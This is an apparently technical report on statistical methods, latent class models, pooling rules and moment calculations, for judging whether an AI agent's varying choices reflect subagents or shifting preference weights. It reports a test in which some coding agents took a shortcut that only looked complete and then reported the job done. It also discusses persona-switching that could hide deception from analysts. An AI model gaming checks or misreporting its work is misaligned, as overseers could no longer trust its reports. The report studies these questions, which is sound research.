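# Evidence beyond statistical fit for telling AI subagents from smoothly varying preference weights

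## Two ways to describe an AI system whose choices vary

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, produce text by random sampling, so the same model can respond differently to the same request. To learn what a model prefers, researchers collect many of its choices and fit a statistical model to them, using methods that economists developed to study shoppers and commuters. These methods can describe the variation in two ways. In the discrete description, the choices come from a few types, each with fixed preferences. In the continuous description, there is one set of preferences, and the weight on each shifts gradually. The discrete description can be taken further, to claim that the types are subagents, parts of the system with their own goals.

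Suppose a software company uses an AI agent to fix bugs. An agent here is a language model that uses tools, such as a file editor and a command line, over many steps. At several points in each job, the agent can work carefully (read the documentation, run every test) or fast (patch the visible error and move on). An engineer reads the logs of a few hundred episodes, each one continuous run of the agent, and notices that some look careful from start to finish while others look fast. The agent may contain a careful part and a fast part, one of which gets control at the start. Or it may be a single agent that trades care against speed at a rate that varies somewhat between episodes. Logs that can be sorted into "careful" and "fast" are consistent with both explanations.

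Real agents vary from run to run, though the published tests are coarser than the bug-fixing example. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required searching through documents, and counted between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct sequences of actions per ten runs, depending on the model. A different sequence of searches does not necessarily reflect a different preference. A coding test in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) is closer to the example. The agent works in a small repository, where it can either do the job properly or take a shortcut that only looks complete, and one check on its work is hidden from it. In 12 runs, most of the fourteen configurations never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done; Codex and Gemini CLI, the coding agents of OpenAI and Google,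 did so twice. Each scenario ran only three times per configuration, which is far too few to distinguish types from shifting weights. Even ranking coding agents takes tens of runs, according to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026).

### From choices to utilities

The standard procedure for measuring a language model's preferences comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). They compiled 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid strike, and showed them to each model two at a time. The model had to choose the outcome it would prefer, answering only "A" or "B". In most experiments they ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1.0 (temperature controls how random the sampling is). They also swapped the order of the two options and asked again. The share of answers favouring an outcome, pooled over both orders, estimates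 the probability that the model picks it over the other.

The next step turns these probabilities into utilities, numbers that are higher for outcomes the model prefers. Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome $x$ a mean utility $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$. They then supposed that at every choice each option receives a fresh, normally distributed utility and the larger one wins, which yields

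$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s}\right),\qquad d=\mu(x)-\mu(y),\qquad s^2=\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y).$$

Here $d$ is the gap between the two mean utilities, $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise in that gap, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Statisticians call this a Thurstonian model. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so the procedure first fits the model to a random selection of pairs. It then adds pairs that have close estimated utilities and whose outcomes have been compared few times, and fits the model again. If the fitted utilities predict choices left out of the fit, the preferences are coherent in the sense that one ranking underlies them. Mazeika and colleagues found that prediction improved with the size of the AI model, and that in the largest AI models fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which A is preferred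 to B, B to C and C to A.

Asking each question with the options in both orders matters because models often favour a letter. When GPT-4o had no firm preference it tended to answer "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B", whichever outcome that letter stood for. Mazeika and colleagues read this as a way of expressing indifference, and averaging over the two orders turns it into a 50–50 split. They have decent evidence for this reading, since averaging made the utilities fit better across a wide range of models. Averaging works well for ranking outcomes, but it hides differences that matter in the bug-fixing example. A 50–50 split between careful and fast can come from an agent that always answers "A", one that in effect tosses a coin each time, or one that is careful in half its episodes and fast in the other half. If every question opens a new conversation and ends after one letter,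 nothing in the data links one choice to the next, so telling these agents apart requires several choices from the same episode.

### One weight, two classes or a smooth spread

Economists usually describe an option by its attributes. A plan for fixing a bug has some amount of care and some amount of speed, and its utility is a weighted sum, $V = \beta_{\text{care}}\times\text{care} + \beta_{\text{speed}}\times\text{speed}$. The numbers $\beta$ are preference weights, and each one gives how much its attribute counts in the choice. The logit choice model then sets

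$$P(\text{careful})=\frac{e^{V_{\text{careful}}}}{e^{V_{\text{careful}}}+e^{V_{\text{fast}}}},\qquad \log\frac{P(\text{careful})}{P(\text{fast})}=V_{\text{careful}}-V_{\text{fast}}.$$

In the logit model, the log-odds of choosing the careful plan equal the difference in utility. The model resembles the Thurstonian one, but its random noise has a slightly different shape and its algebra is easier. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had language models choose between hotel rooms in 240 dilemmas. They used the logit model to estimate a weight for each attribute, such as the view, floor and price, then converted the weights into the amount each language model would pay for a harbour view.

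When a language model gives a one-letter answer, the logit form holds almost by construction, because the model assigns a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next and converts the scores to probabilities with the same exponential formula. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) observes that the gap between the scores for "A" and "B" determines which option ranks higher. Whether that gap behaves like a weighted sum of care and speed has to be tested separately. There is also no single gap to inspect when an agent settles into a careful or a fast style over forty steps.

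So far the weights are constant. To let them differ, economists use a mixture, which Vij and Krueger (2017), in *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models*, set out in general form. Let $y_1,\dots,y_T$ be the choices in one episode and $\beta$ the weights in force during it. Given $\beta$, the choices are independent, so their joint probability is a product of logit probabilities. Nobody observes $\beta$, so the model averages that product over the mixing distribution $f(\beta)$, the distribution of weights across episodes:

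$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T)=\int\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid\beta)\right]f(\beta)\,d\beta .$$

If the weights can take only a few values $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_S$, with shares $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_S$, the integral becomes a sum:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T)=\sum_{s=1}^{S}\pi_s\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid\beta_s).$$

This is the latent class model. *Attitudes and Latent Class Choice Models using Machine Learning* (Torres Lahoz, Pereira and colleagues, 2023) defines latent classes as unobserved groups, and an individual belongs to each group with some probability. Both formulas take the product before averaging, because the weights are drawn once per episode and stay fixed for every choice in it. A careful first choice is therefore informative about the second.

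Take two equally common classes. Episodes in the fast class choose the careful plan with probability 0.2, which is log-odds of about −1.39. Episodes in the careful class choose it with probability 0.8, or log-odds of about +1.39. For the continuous version, let the log-odds follow a bell-shaped curve centred on zero (the standard logistic distribution), which makes the probability of choosing the careful plan equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Any single choice comes out careful half the time in both versions, and also in an agent with one fixed weight and log-odds of zero. With five choices per episode the picture changes:

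| Careful choices out of five | One fixed weight | Two classes | Continuous spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 16.4% | 16.7% |
| 1 | 15.6% | 20.8% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 31.3% | 12.8% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 12.8% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 15.6% | 20.8% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 16.4% | 16.7% |

About 6% of episodes are unanimous with one fixed weight, compared with about a third in both mixtures, so a modest sample would rule out the fixed weight. Telling the two mixtures apart would take several hundred episodes of this length. Longer episodes make this considerably easier. With twenty choices each, an even split of ten careful and ten fast occurs in 0.2% of episodes under the two classes and 4.8% under the continuous spread. A smooth curve with two humps would remove much of that difference, which is one reason fit alone does little to show which description is correct.

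The latent class model also sorts episodes into classes. By Bayes' rule, an episode with four careful choices out of five has a probability of about 98% of belonging to the careful class. The analyst chooses the names of the classes, though. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, models an AI that chooses for a person, following the person's utility with some probability and its own utility otherwise. With at least four alternatives and enough different menus, an analyst who sees only the AI's choices can generally recover both utilities but cannot tell which is the person's, because swapping the two labels (and the two probabilities) leaves every prediction unchanged.

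### What the weights belong to

In economics, preference weights usually belong to a person, who remains the same person from one choice to the next. In an AI system, the weights could belong to any of several things, and the meaning of a class depends on which one the analyst picks.

If the units are different models, each class is a group of models. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, compared two Google models, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B, on dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, and found a correlation of only 0.06 between their overall rankings. Someone who pooled the two models' answers would have good reason to fit two classes, but would learn nothing about parts inside either model. Likewise, if the units are separate training runs of one design, each class is a group of trained networks.

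Prompts raise a similar but less obvious problem. When Reusens and colleagues told a model that the guest was on a business trip paid for by the company, its willingness to pay rose, and when they told it the guest was a student on a tight budget, it fell. A data set that mixes the two prompts can show two clusters of weights because there were two kinds of prompt, even if the model has a single set of weights that responds to information about the user.

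That leaves variation between episodes of one model under one prompt. The episode is the natural unit for a claim about subagents, because they would coexist in a single trained network and the claim therefore needs variation within that network.

Reusens and colleagues would object to mixing at this level. They fitted a plain logit to each model and argued that a mixture was unwarranted because repeated answers from one model under one configuration are independent draws from a single distribution and vary only through sampling noise. This is reasonable for their design, since they wanted the average weights of one model and set the temperature to 0 to suppress the randomness. The argument is too strong as a general rule, because an episode may have its own weights that last from its first choice to its final one. Longer episodes can show whether it does, and the table above gives the sort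 of pattern to look for. Sampling noise at an early step could even create these weights, if the first few actions commit the agent to a style that it then keeps up.

### The question left over once the discrete model fits

This report uses three terms from research on the insides of language models. A persona is a character that a model enacts, with traits and preferences that can differ from those of its default assistant character. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) covers several, including an "evil" one induced with a prompt. A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read some quantity, such as the utility of a task, from a network's activations, which are the numbers that pass between its layers. Steering means adding a chosen direction to those activations and checking whether behaviour changes. A successful probe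 shows that the information is present in the network, and steering tests whether the network's choices depend on it.

The discrete description has already had some success on statistical fit. Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair in four sets of 50 items, using four wordings and both option orders. They fitted a single ranking to each model's answers, then a mixture of up to five rankings. On held-out pairs, the mixture matched or beat the single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and on ordering isotopes by half-life. Their mixture draws a ranking separately for each comparison, so it does not include a type that lasts through an episode. They claim only that the models behave as if several orderings were at work, and they say that they imply no mechanism and have not independently validated the components.

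Suppose an engineer fits both descriptions to the bug-fixing agent, episode by episode, and finds that two classes predict its choices better than one shifting weight. What else would have to be true to justify saying that the agent contains a careful subagent and a fast one?

Several kinds of evidence could help distinguish subagents from smoothly varying preference weights. The distribution of an agent's behaviour might split into two peaks when researchers intervene on it, or its behaviour might switch when the context changes and then stay switched. An agent that is careful about tests in one episode might also be careful about documentation and deletions in that episode. The fast and careful styles might use separate representations of what is preferable or share one, and researchers might or might not be able to remove the fast disposition while leaving the careful one intact. Researchers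 can also deliberately train a known disposition into a model to test whether any of these methods would detect it.

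## What calling a class a subagent adds

A latent class is only a set of preference weights that some episodes share. A subagent, as this report uses the word, is a part of a system, and that part has its own goals, persists, is separable from the other parts and influences what the whole does. So an engineer who moves from "this agent's episodes fall into two classes" to "this agent contains two subagents" has added several claims. The list below orders them by strength, in an ordering that is this report's own. Each step adds a new prediction.

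1. The choices fall into discrete types. A few sets of preference weights should then describe the agent's choices, with little in between.
2. The types persist. A careful first step should then predict a careful tenth step in the same episode. If the agent drew a new type at every step, its first step would carry no such information.
3. Each type has a separable mechanism. Damage to whatever produces the fast style should then leave the careful style working. Persistence alone does not predict this, because one mechanism with an adjustable setting could produce both styles and keep the setting fixed for an episode.
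4. Each mechanism pursues a goal flexibly. Suppose the engineer makes it impossible to skip the test suite. A mechanism with the goal of finishing early should look for another shortcut, while a mere habit of skipping tests would have nothing to put in its place.
5. The parts interact, for example by bargaining or vetoing. The careful part might accept an untested patch in one file in return for full tests in another, in which case raising the stakes in the first file would change what happens in the second. Parts that simply take turns would not produce that.

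The definition of a subagent does not require interaction, since two parts that take turns and never interact would still be two subagents. It does not require visible types either. Two goal-directed parts can combine so that the system's choices show no types, as a short calculation below shows.

### Committees that refuse to trade

The best-known argument for modelling an agent as a set of interacting parts comes from *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019), which describes a hypothetical agent that prefers pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and a pizza with both toppings to a pizza with either. The agent won't trade pepperoni for mushroom or the reverse, whereas an indifferent agent would accept free swaps in both directions. A single utility function has to rank one topping above the other or tie them, and neither fits this behaviour.

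The pizza agent's preferences do fit a committee of two, where one member cares only about pepperoni, the other cares only about mushrooms, and the committee changes its pizza only when nobody objects. Wentworth argued that any preferences without cycles can be represented this way. Each member's utility is one dimension, and the agent prefers B to A exactly when B is higher on every dimension. The smallest number of members that works is called the order dimension, which is two for the pizza agent and finite whenever the number of options is finite.

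Wentworth extended the idea to agents whose preferences depend on the path they took. A traveller might prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, and Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. He split "New York" into two hidden states, one for each route, which look the same from outside, so the committee representation works again. His main real-world example was a financial market, where the hidden state is the distribution of wealth among the traders.

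The bug-fixing agent seems to fit this account. Halfway through a careful plan, it may refuse to switch to a fast one, and vice versa. A committee with one member for care and one for speed would behave the same way. But a language model's input includes its own earlier steps, so the hidden state could just be the transcript so far.

Readers of the post raised the general objection that the committee describes an agent's preferences but not the mechanism behind them. A committee can equally well represent an agent that declines to rank two options because it lacks information or the time to compute an answer, so what is true of committees need not be true of every agent they can represent. Wentworth accepted that behaviour and architecture are different questions, but conjectured a connection. He thought a system built from real subagents would stay efficient as evolution rearranged it, while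 most other designs would lose efficiency with almost any change. He therefore expected subagent-like behaviour to evolve mostly in systems with subagent-like parts. This argument is about what evolution is likely to find, and he said the real test would be to look inside things like bacteria and trained neural networks.

Four years later he changed his mind about the efficiency. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and a co-author argued that a committee with vetoes leaves gains on the table. In their example two people share a pizza and have these utilities:

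| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David have a pizza, and a few times in a row someone offers to replace it with a random one. They accept only if both prefer the new pizza. John vetoes a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a move from anchovy to pepperoni, yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. So before any offers arrive, they sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on the first move and David gives up his on the second. A lottery decides whether each promise takes effect, with the odds set so that they expect to end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. The contract benefits both of them by replacing some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni. When both promises take effect, the pair has one complete ranking (from best to worst, sausage, pepperoni, anchovy,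 mushroom, cheese) and behaves like a single utility maximiser.

If this is right, subagents that bargain well end up looking like one agent. Vetoes would show in behaviour only where bargaining had failed or never taken place. The post lists some weaknesses in its argument. John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and the contract may fail to attract both of them if they expect different offers.

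Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who hopes to use gaps in preferences to build AI systems that do not resist shutdown, replied that the result depends on the veto rule. Under that rule, an agent rejects any offer that one of its utility functions ranks below what it has now, whatever it could trade for afterwards. Thornley proposed a rule that lets the agent look ahead. An agent that has mushroom and knows that accepting anchovy will lead to an offer of pepperoni takes the anchovy. It can therefore reach pepperoni without forming a preference between anchovy and the other two. An agent that cannot look ahead misses out on pepperoni, but it does not know this and so has no reason to change. Thornley granted that a far-sighted designer, or perhaps the training process, could fill in a short-sighted agent's preferences for it. Another reader objected that Thornley's rule also fills them in, through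 a series of arbitrary choices.

In the narrow dispute, Thornley seems to be right that avoiding the loss requires foresight but not a complete ranking. Whichever argument holds, though, a refusal to trade in either direction is weak evidence for subagents. Real subagents may stop refusing trades if the contract argument holds, and if Thornley's reply holds, a single far-sighted agent can keep gaps in its preferences without having any subagents.

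### How pooling hides subagents or reveals them

A veto is one way for parts to settle on a joint choice. When the parts choose with probabilities, the general term is a pooling rule, meaning the rule that combines the choice probabilities of several subagents into the system's own. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, compare the two standard rules. If subagent $i$ picks option $o$ with probability $P_i(o)$ and has influence $w_i$ (the influences are not negative and sum to one), the rules are

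$$P_{\text{lin}}(o)=\sum_i w_iP_i(o),\qquad P_{\log}(o)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{w_i}.$$

Linear pooling averages the probabilities. Logarithmic pooling raises each probability to the power of its influence and multiplies the results, and $Z$ rescales the products so that they sum to one.

Now let every subagent be a logit chooser with its own utilities $V_i(o)$, so that $P_i(o)=e^{V_i(o)}/Z_i$. Putting this into the logarithmic rule gives

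$$P_{\log}(o)\;\propto\;\prod_i\left(\frac{e^{V_i(o)}}{Z_i}\right)^{w_i}\;\propto\;e^{\sum_i w_iV_i(o)}.$$

The constants $Z_i$ are the same for every option, so they drop out. The result is exactly one logit chooser whose utility for each option is the weighted average of the subagents' utilities. If those utilities are weighted sums of care and speed, the preference weights average in the same way. Two subagents with care weights of 3 and 1 and equal influence behave like one agent with a care weight of 2. If the first one's influence grows gradually to 80%, the combined care weight rises gradually from 2 to 2.6. A single set of smoothly varying preference weights will therefore fit perfectly, even though there are two subagents.

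Lee and colleagues describe linear pooling as a random dictatorship, because it is equivalent to picking one subagent by lottery and letting it decide. Over a whole episode the timing of the lottery matters. For choices $y_1,\dots,y_T$, a lottery before every choice and a single lottery at the start give, respectively,

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\sum_i w_iP_i(y_t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_i w_i\prod_{t=1}^{T}P_i(y_t).$$

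The right-hand formula is the latent class model with subagents in place of classes. The left-hand formula gives independent choices, each with the same averaged probabilities.

Suppose one subagent picks the careful plan with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and they have equal influence. Their log-odds are about +2.2 and −2.2, which average to zero, so the logarithmic pool picks the careful plan half the time. A lottery before every choice also gives one half, since that is the average of 0.9 and 0.1. Over ten choices the results are:

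| Careful choices out of ten | Logarithmic pool | Lottery before every choice | One lottery per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 9 or 10 | 2.1% | 2.1% | 73.6% |
| 2, 3, 7 or 8 | 32.2% | 32.2% | 25.1% |
| 4, 5 or 6 | 65.6% | 65.6% | 1.3% |

All three columns have the same subagents. With one lottery per episode, the most common results are nine careful choices out of ten and one out of ten, so an engineer reading the logs would immediately see two classes. The other two columns are identical to each other, and both match a single agent that tosses a fair coin.

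Varying the options can separate the two identical columns. Suppose the engineer makes the careful plan more attractive to both subagents, multiplying each one's odds of choosing it by nine. The logarithmic pool then picks the careful plan 90% of the time, but the lottery before every choice picks it only 74% of the time, because the subagent that favours speed has only reached even odds. A single agent that responds weakly to the change could also produce 74%. If the engineer made the same change again, that agent would pick the careful plan 89% of the time and the lottery would pick it 95% of the time. The engineer therefore needs at least three versions of the options and enough runs to detect that difference.

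There is some reason to expect logarithmic pooling inside a language model, because, as Lee and colleagues point out, any way of splitting the network's token scores into a sum corresponds exactly to a logarithmic pool. If two parts of a network each contribute to the scores, their preferences blend at every token. A lottery that lasts for an episode, by contrast, needs its result stored somewhere. The transcript could store it if the first few steps commit the agent to a style.

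In a mixed case, two subagents could blend logarithmically with influences that stay fixed within an episode but differ between episodes. The episodes would show a continuous spread if the influences range evenly from all-careful to all-fast, and two classes if the influences are nearly always at one extreme or the other. The shape of the mixing distribution then reflects how influence varies, and is little evidence of whether there are subagents.

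### Any agent splits into subagents on paper

Lee and colleagues use the logarithmic pool to ask when subagents benefit from forming a larger agent. They make strong simplifying assumptions. They treat an agent as a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes, all with nonzero probability, and everything happens in a single step. An agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome, which they justify by noting that language-model training maximises the log-probability of text. A subagent benefits from joining if its expected utility is higher when the pool chooses than when it chooses alone.

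They prove that when there are only two outcomes, combining two subagents with different beliefs cannot make one better off without making the other worse off. The careful and fast subagents are an example. Each has an expected utility of about −0.33 when choosing alone, but −1.20 in the 50–50 pool, because half the time the pool does what that subagent would do only one time in ten. Under linear pooling, no composition can benefit one subagent without harming another, regardless of the number of outcomes.

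With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can benefit every subagent. Suppose the bug-fixing agent has a third plan, writing one targeted test and then patching the error. Each subagent would choose this compromise 60% of the time, its own favourite just under 40% and the other's favourite 0.01%. The logarithmic pool picks the compromise 98% of the time, because each subagent's strong aversion almost eliminates the other's favourite. Each subagent's expected utility rises from −0.67 to −0.60. A random dictatorship would pick the compromise only 60% of the time. Subagents that blend may therefore look like an agent that compromises more reliably than either subagent would alone, but a single agent that likes compromises would look the same.

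The most important theorem for interpreting data is Lee and colleagues' result that any distribution with no zero probabilities factors into any number of distinct subagents under logarithmic pooling. For example, an agent that picks the careful plan half the time splits into subagents that pick it with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and equally well into subagents at 0.8 and 0.2 or at 0.99 and 0.01. Lee and colleagues also prove that an analyst can fix some of the subagents in advance and still complete the set, given at least two more to work with. An analyst could therefore specify a saboteur, add two suitable subagents, and reproduce the model's behaviour exactly, so the existence of a decomposition is not evidence that the model contains those subagents.

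Requiring that every subagent benefits would rule out some decompositions. If a distribution has a decomposition in which every subagent strictly benefits, so does every distribution close enough to it. But a subagent can gain from joining a group while one of the smaller subagents within that subagent loses. An analyst who splits an agent more finely can therefore get a different answer about who benefits, even though the agent hasn't changed.

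Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", named after Luigi's antagonist in Nintendo's games, in which training a model to be helpful can make it easier to elicit the opposite character. Their theorem takes a decomposition into personas as given. If the benevolent persona gains influence while the model's overall behaviour stays close to what it was, and other personas that point the same way keep their influence, then at least one opposing persona must also gain some. This is close to an accounting identity, and it holds for whichever decomposition the analyst starts with. A second theorem shows that, to a first approximation, bringing out the antagonist and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than only reinforcing the benevolent persona. Lee and colleagues call the analysis a theoretical baseline, and say that the components need not be interpretable to humans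 or correspond to any identifiable circuit or persona in a trained model. Their results therefore constrain subagents already found by other means, but cannot be used to find them.

### Personas, and agency outside them

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, Anthropic, February 2026) describes what the types in an AI assistant might be. In this account, a network learns in pre-training to predict text of every kind, and to do this well it has to simulate the people and characters who produce the text. Post-training, which turns the network into a product, then refines one character, "the Assistant". Each training example acts as evidence about who the Assistant is, raising the probability of characters who would have given the rewarded answer and lowering that of the others.

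The persona selection model describes a probability distribution over versions of the Assistant. Chance and context influence which version the AI simulates in a given episode, and the Assistant need not be one coherent character across contexts. This account fits naturally with the mixture models economists use, where the distribution over personas serves as the mixing distribution. A careful class and a fast class, for example, could be two versions of the Assistant.

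The versions need not be discrete. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical response, proposes a persona space, in which a model's dispositions in a given conversation are a combination of activations along several "persona vectors", or directions that correspond to character traits. It also holds that some personas, such as the assistant and an "evil" one, are distinguishable in principled ways and have dedicated mechanisms. These ideas are compatible because two personas can be far apart in a continuous space, with many mixtures between them that the model could enact but rarely does.

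Whether a persona counts as a subagent depends on where the agency is. Marks and colleagues define agency, roughly, as having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring the preferred states about. This is close to the flexible pursuit of a goal in the list above. They think it makes sense to attribute goals to a character even if it is questionable to attribute them to the network that simulates it. They then describe a spectrum of views on whether all the agency in an AI assistant belongs to the Assistant character.

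In the "operating system" view, at one end, the network is a neutral simulator and only the characters have goals. In the strict version of this view, the network is still a pure predictor of text after post-training. In a looser version, there can be small additions, such as a filter that blocks sexual content, but they don't amount to new agency. In the "shoggoth" view, at the other end, named after a monster from horror fiction, the network has goals of its own, possibly alien ones, and plays the Assistant as an actor plays a part. It could in principle stop playing the Assistant, so understanding the Assistant would not be enough to predict the system.

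The "router" view lies between them. Post-training might create a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to enact, and its choices can serve a goal that no persona has. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to estimate how bored the user is getting and switch personas when boredom rises. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement, even if none of its personas had that goal. Marks and colleagues expect such a router to be crude compared with the personas. Its goal would be predictable from the training, it might fail in unfamiliar situations, and the model would still be enacting some persona at any moment.

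There may also be other characters, or a story, between the network and the Assistant. One such character could be an "actor", a human-like persona that plays the Assistant. The actor doesn't change behaviour if it plays the part faithfully and stays in character, but it might distort the part for its own ends. The network might also simulate a story about the Assistant, such as one in which a helpful assistant slowly becomes corrupt. The Assistant would not intend this change, which would come from an implied author or the plot itself.

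Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect that personas account for most of the agency. Post-training may mostly draw out abilities that the network already has, and reusing its ability to simulate goal-directed characters is an easy way to fit the training data. But agency without personas is certainly possible, since networks that learned chess and Go from scratch, with no human games to imitate, became superhuman. Longer post-training could produce more of this kind of agency, though Marks and colleagues, going by impression rather than measurement, did not notice their model predicting behaviour any worse as post-training grew during 2025.

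Their most interesting evidence comes from having a model continue an unfinished user message about a coin toss. The message gives the model one task if the coin lands heads and another if it lands tails, and stops just before the result. In one version, heads means a probability question about dice and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants it systematically favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while the pre-trained network it came from typically stayed near 50%. The Assistant is not speaking at that point, so the preference affects text outside the Assistant's own turns. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has acquired the Assistant's preferences. It could also be simulating a story in which the Assistant gets the outcomes it prefers, or the Assistant's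 traits could be leaking into everything the network writes, which is how the operating system view explains the result.

Other evidence counts against the stronger shoggoth views. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as a fragment of a computer file, much as a pre-trained network would, and showed no sign of a goal. Marks and colleagues conclude that none of these observations provides much evidence about which view is right, and remain uncertain.

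The router view makes it hardest to infer subagents from classes, as one of their examples shows. A network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events up to 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it might simulate Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob honestly does not know the answer, and Alice is never asked. A latent class model fitted to this second network could recover Alice and Bob perfectly and find two honest types. It would miss the deception, which would be in the rule that switches between the classes and not in either class.

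## Why a better-fitting discrete model does not establish subagents

Statistical fit bears on the weakest of the claims about subagents, that an agent's choices fall into discrete types. To test it, an engineer fits a latent class model and a continuous mixture to the same logs and compares them. The basic measure is the likelihood $L$, the probability that a fitted model gives to the choices the agent actually made. A model with more adjustable numbers can usually reach a higher likelihood, so analysts often use a penalised version, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

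$$\text{BIC}=k\ln n-2\ln L .$$

Here $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters and $n$ is the number of episodes, and the engineer prefers the model with the lower BIC. The engineer can also check which model better predicts episodes left out of the fit. Sfeir, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020) used both fit and held-out prediction to compare latent class models with continuous ones on data about how people travel, in *Semi-nonparametric Latent Class Choice Model with a Flexible Class Membership Component*.

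These are good ways to choose a forecasting model, but the model they select may not describe the process that produced the choices. A calculation with short episodes shows how this can happen.

### What a few choices per episode can reveal

Suppose the bug-fixing agent faces the same choice between a careful and a fast plan $T$ times in each episode, and let $p$ be that episode's probability of choosing the careful one. The chance of $j$ careful choices is then $\binom{T}{j}p^j(1-p)^{T-j}$, which is a polynomial in $p$ of degree $T$. Averaging over episodes replaces each power $p^m$ with its mean $E[p^m]$, the $m$-th moment. The engineer can therefore learn only the first $T$ moments of the distribution of $p$ from the logs. Two distributions that share those moments give the same probabilities for the logs, so collecting more episodes cannot distinguish them.

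For the two equally common classes used earlier, with $p=0.2$ and $p=0.8$, the first three moments are

$$E[p]=0.5,\qquad E[p^2]=\frac{0.04+0.64}{2}=0.34,\qquad E[p^3]=\frac{0.008+0.512}{2}=0.26 .$$

A smooth distribution can have the same first three moments as the two classes. The Beta$(a,a)$ distribution is symmetric between 0 and 1, with mean one half and variance $1/(4(2a+1))$. The two classes each lie 0.3 from the mean, so their variance is 0.09, which the Beta distribution matches when $a=8/9$, or about 0.889. The third moments also match, because both distributions are symmetric about one half. The Beta curve is flat when $a=1$, so at $a=8/9$ it is nearly flat, with a slight rise towards the ends.

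A third distribution also shares these moments. Under it, the AI always chooses the fast plan in 18% of episodes and always chooses the careful plan in another 18%. In the other 64%, it makes each choice independently, with equal probability for each plan.

| Result | Two classes | Smooth curve | Always fast, always careful or coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No careful choices out of three | 26.0% | 26.0% | 26.0% |
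| One out of three | 24.0% | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| Two out of three | 24.0% | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| Three out of three | 26.0% | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| Two out of four | 15.4% | 19.0% | 24.0% |

With three choices per episode, nothing in the logs can separate these accounts, but a BIC comparison will still favor one of them. Suppose the agent has the two classes and the engineer logs 1,000 episodes. The two-class model has three adjustable numbers (two probabilities and a share) and a Beta curve has two, so their penalties differ by $\ln 1000\approx 6.9$. The extra number offsets about one point of that on average by fitting noise. The BIC will therefore typically be about six points lower for the smooth curve, even though the two-class model is correct.

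A fourth choice brings in the fourth moment, which is 0.2056 for the two classes and 0.2116 for the curve. The chance of a 2–2 split is

$$6\,E[p^2(1-p)^2]=6\left(E[p^2]-2E[p^3]+E[p^4]\right),$$

which comes to $6(0.34-0.52+0.2056)=15.4\%$ for the classes and $6(0.34-0.52+0.2116)=19.0\%$ for the curve. An engineer choosing between exactly these two distributions would need about 450 episodes to detect the difference four times out of five, at a 5% risk of a false alarm.

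In principle, four choices per episode are enough to identify the two classes. The first four moments imply that $E\big[((p-0.5)^2-0.09)^2\big]=0$, which can only be true if $p$ is always 0.2 or 0.8. No such condition identifies the smooth curve. Three classes at about 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90, with the middle one holding 43% of episodes, reproduce the curve's predictions exactly for up to five choices per episode. Longer episodes would distinguish these three classes from the curve, but some larger set of classes would then match it. The engineer can therefore rule out two classes, but not classes in general. She also can't rule out smooth curves in general, since a curve with sufficiently narrow humps at 0.2 and 0.8 can match the two classes arbitrarily closely.

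### Changing the menu

Varying the options provides information that repeating one choice cannot. Suppose the engineer makes the careful plan so attractive that the odds of choosing it rise sixteenfold in every episode. The probability of choosing it rises from 0.2 to 0.8 in the fast class and from 0.8 to 0.985 in the careful class, so 10.8% of choices are still fast, compared with 14.0% under the smooth curve. Even with one choice per episode, about 600 episodes would usually be enough to detect that difference. The change has to be large, though. If the odds rise only fourfold, 27.9% of choices are fast under the two classes and 29.1% under the smooth curve, and the engineer would need about 10,000 episodes to detect the difference.

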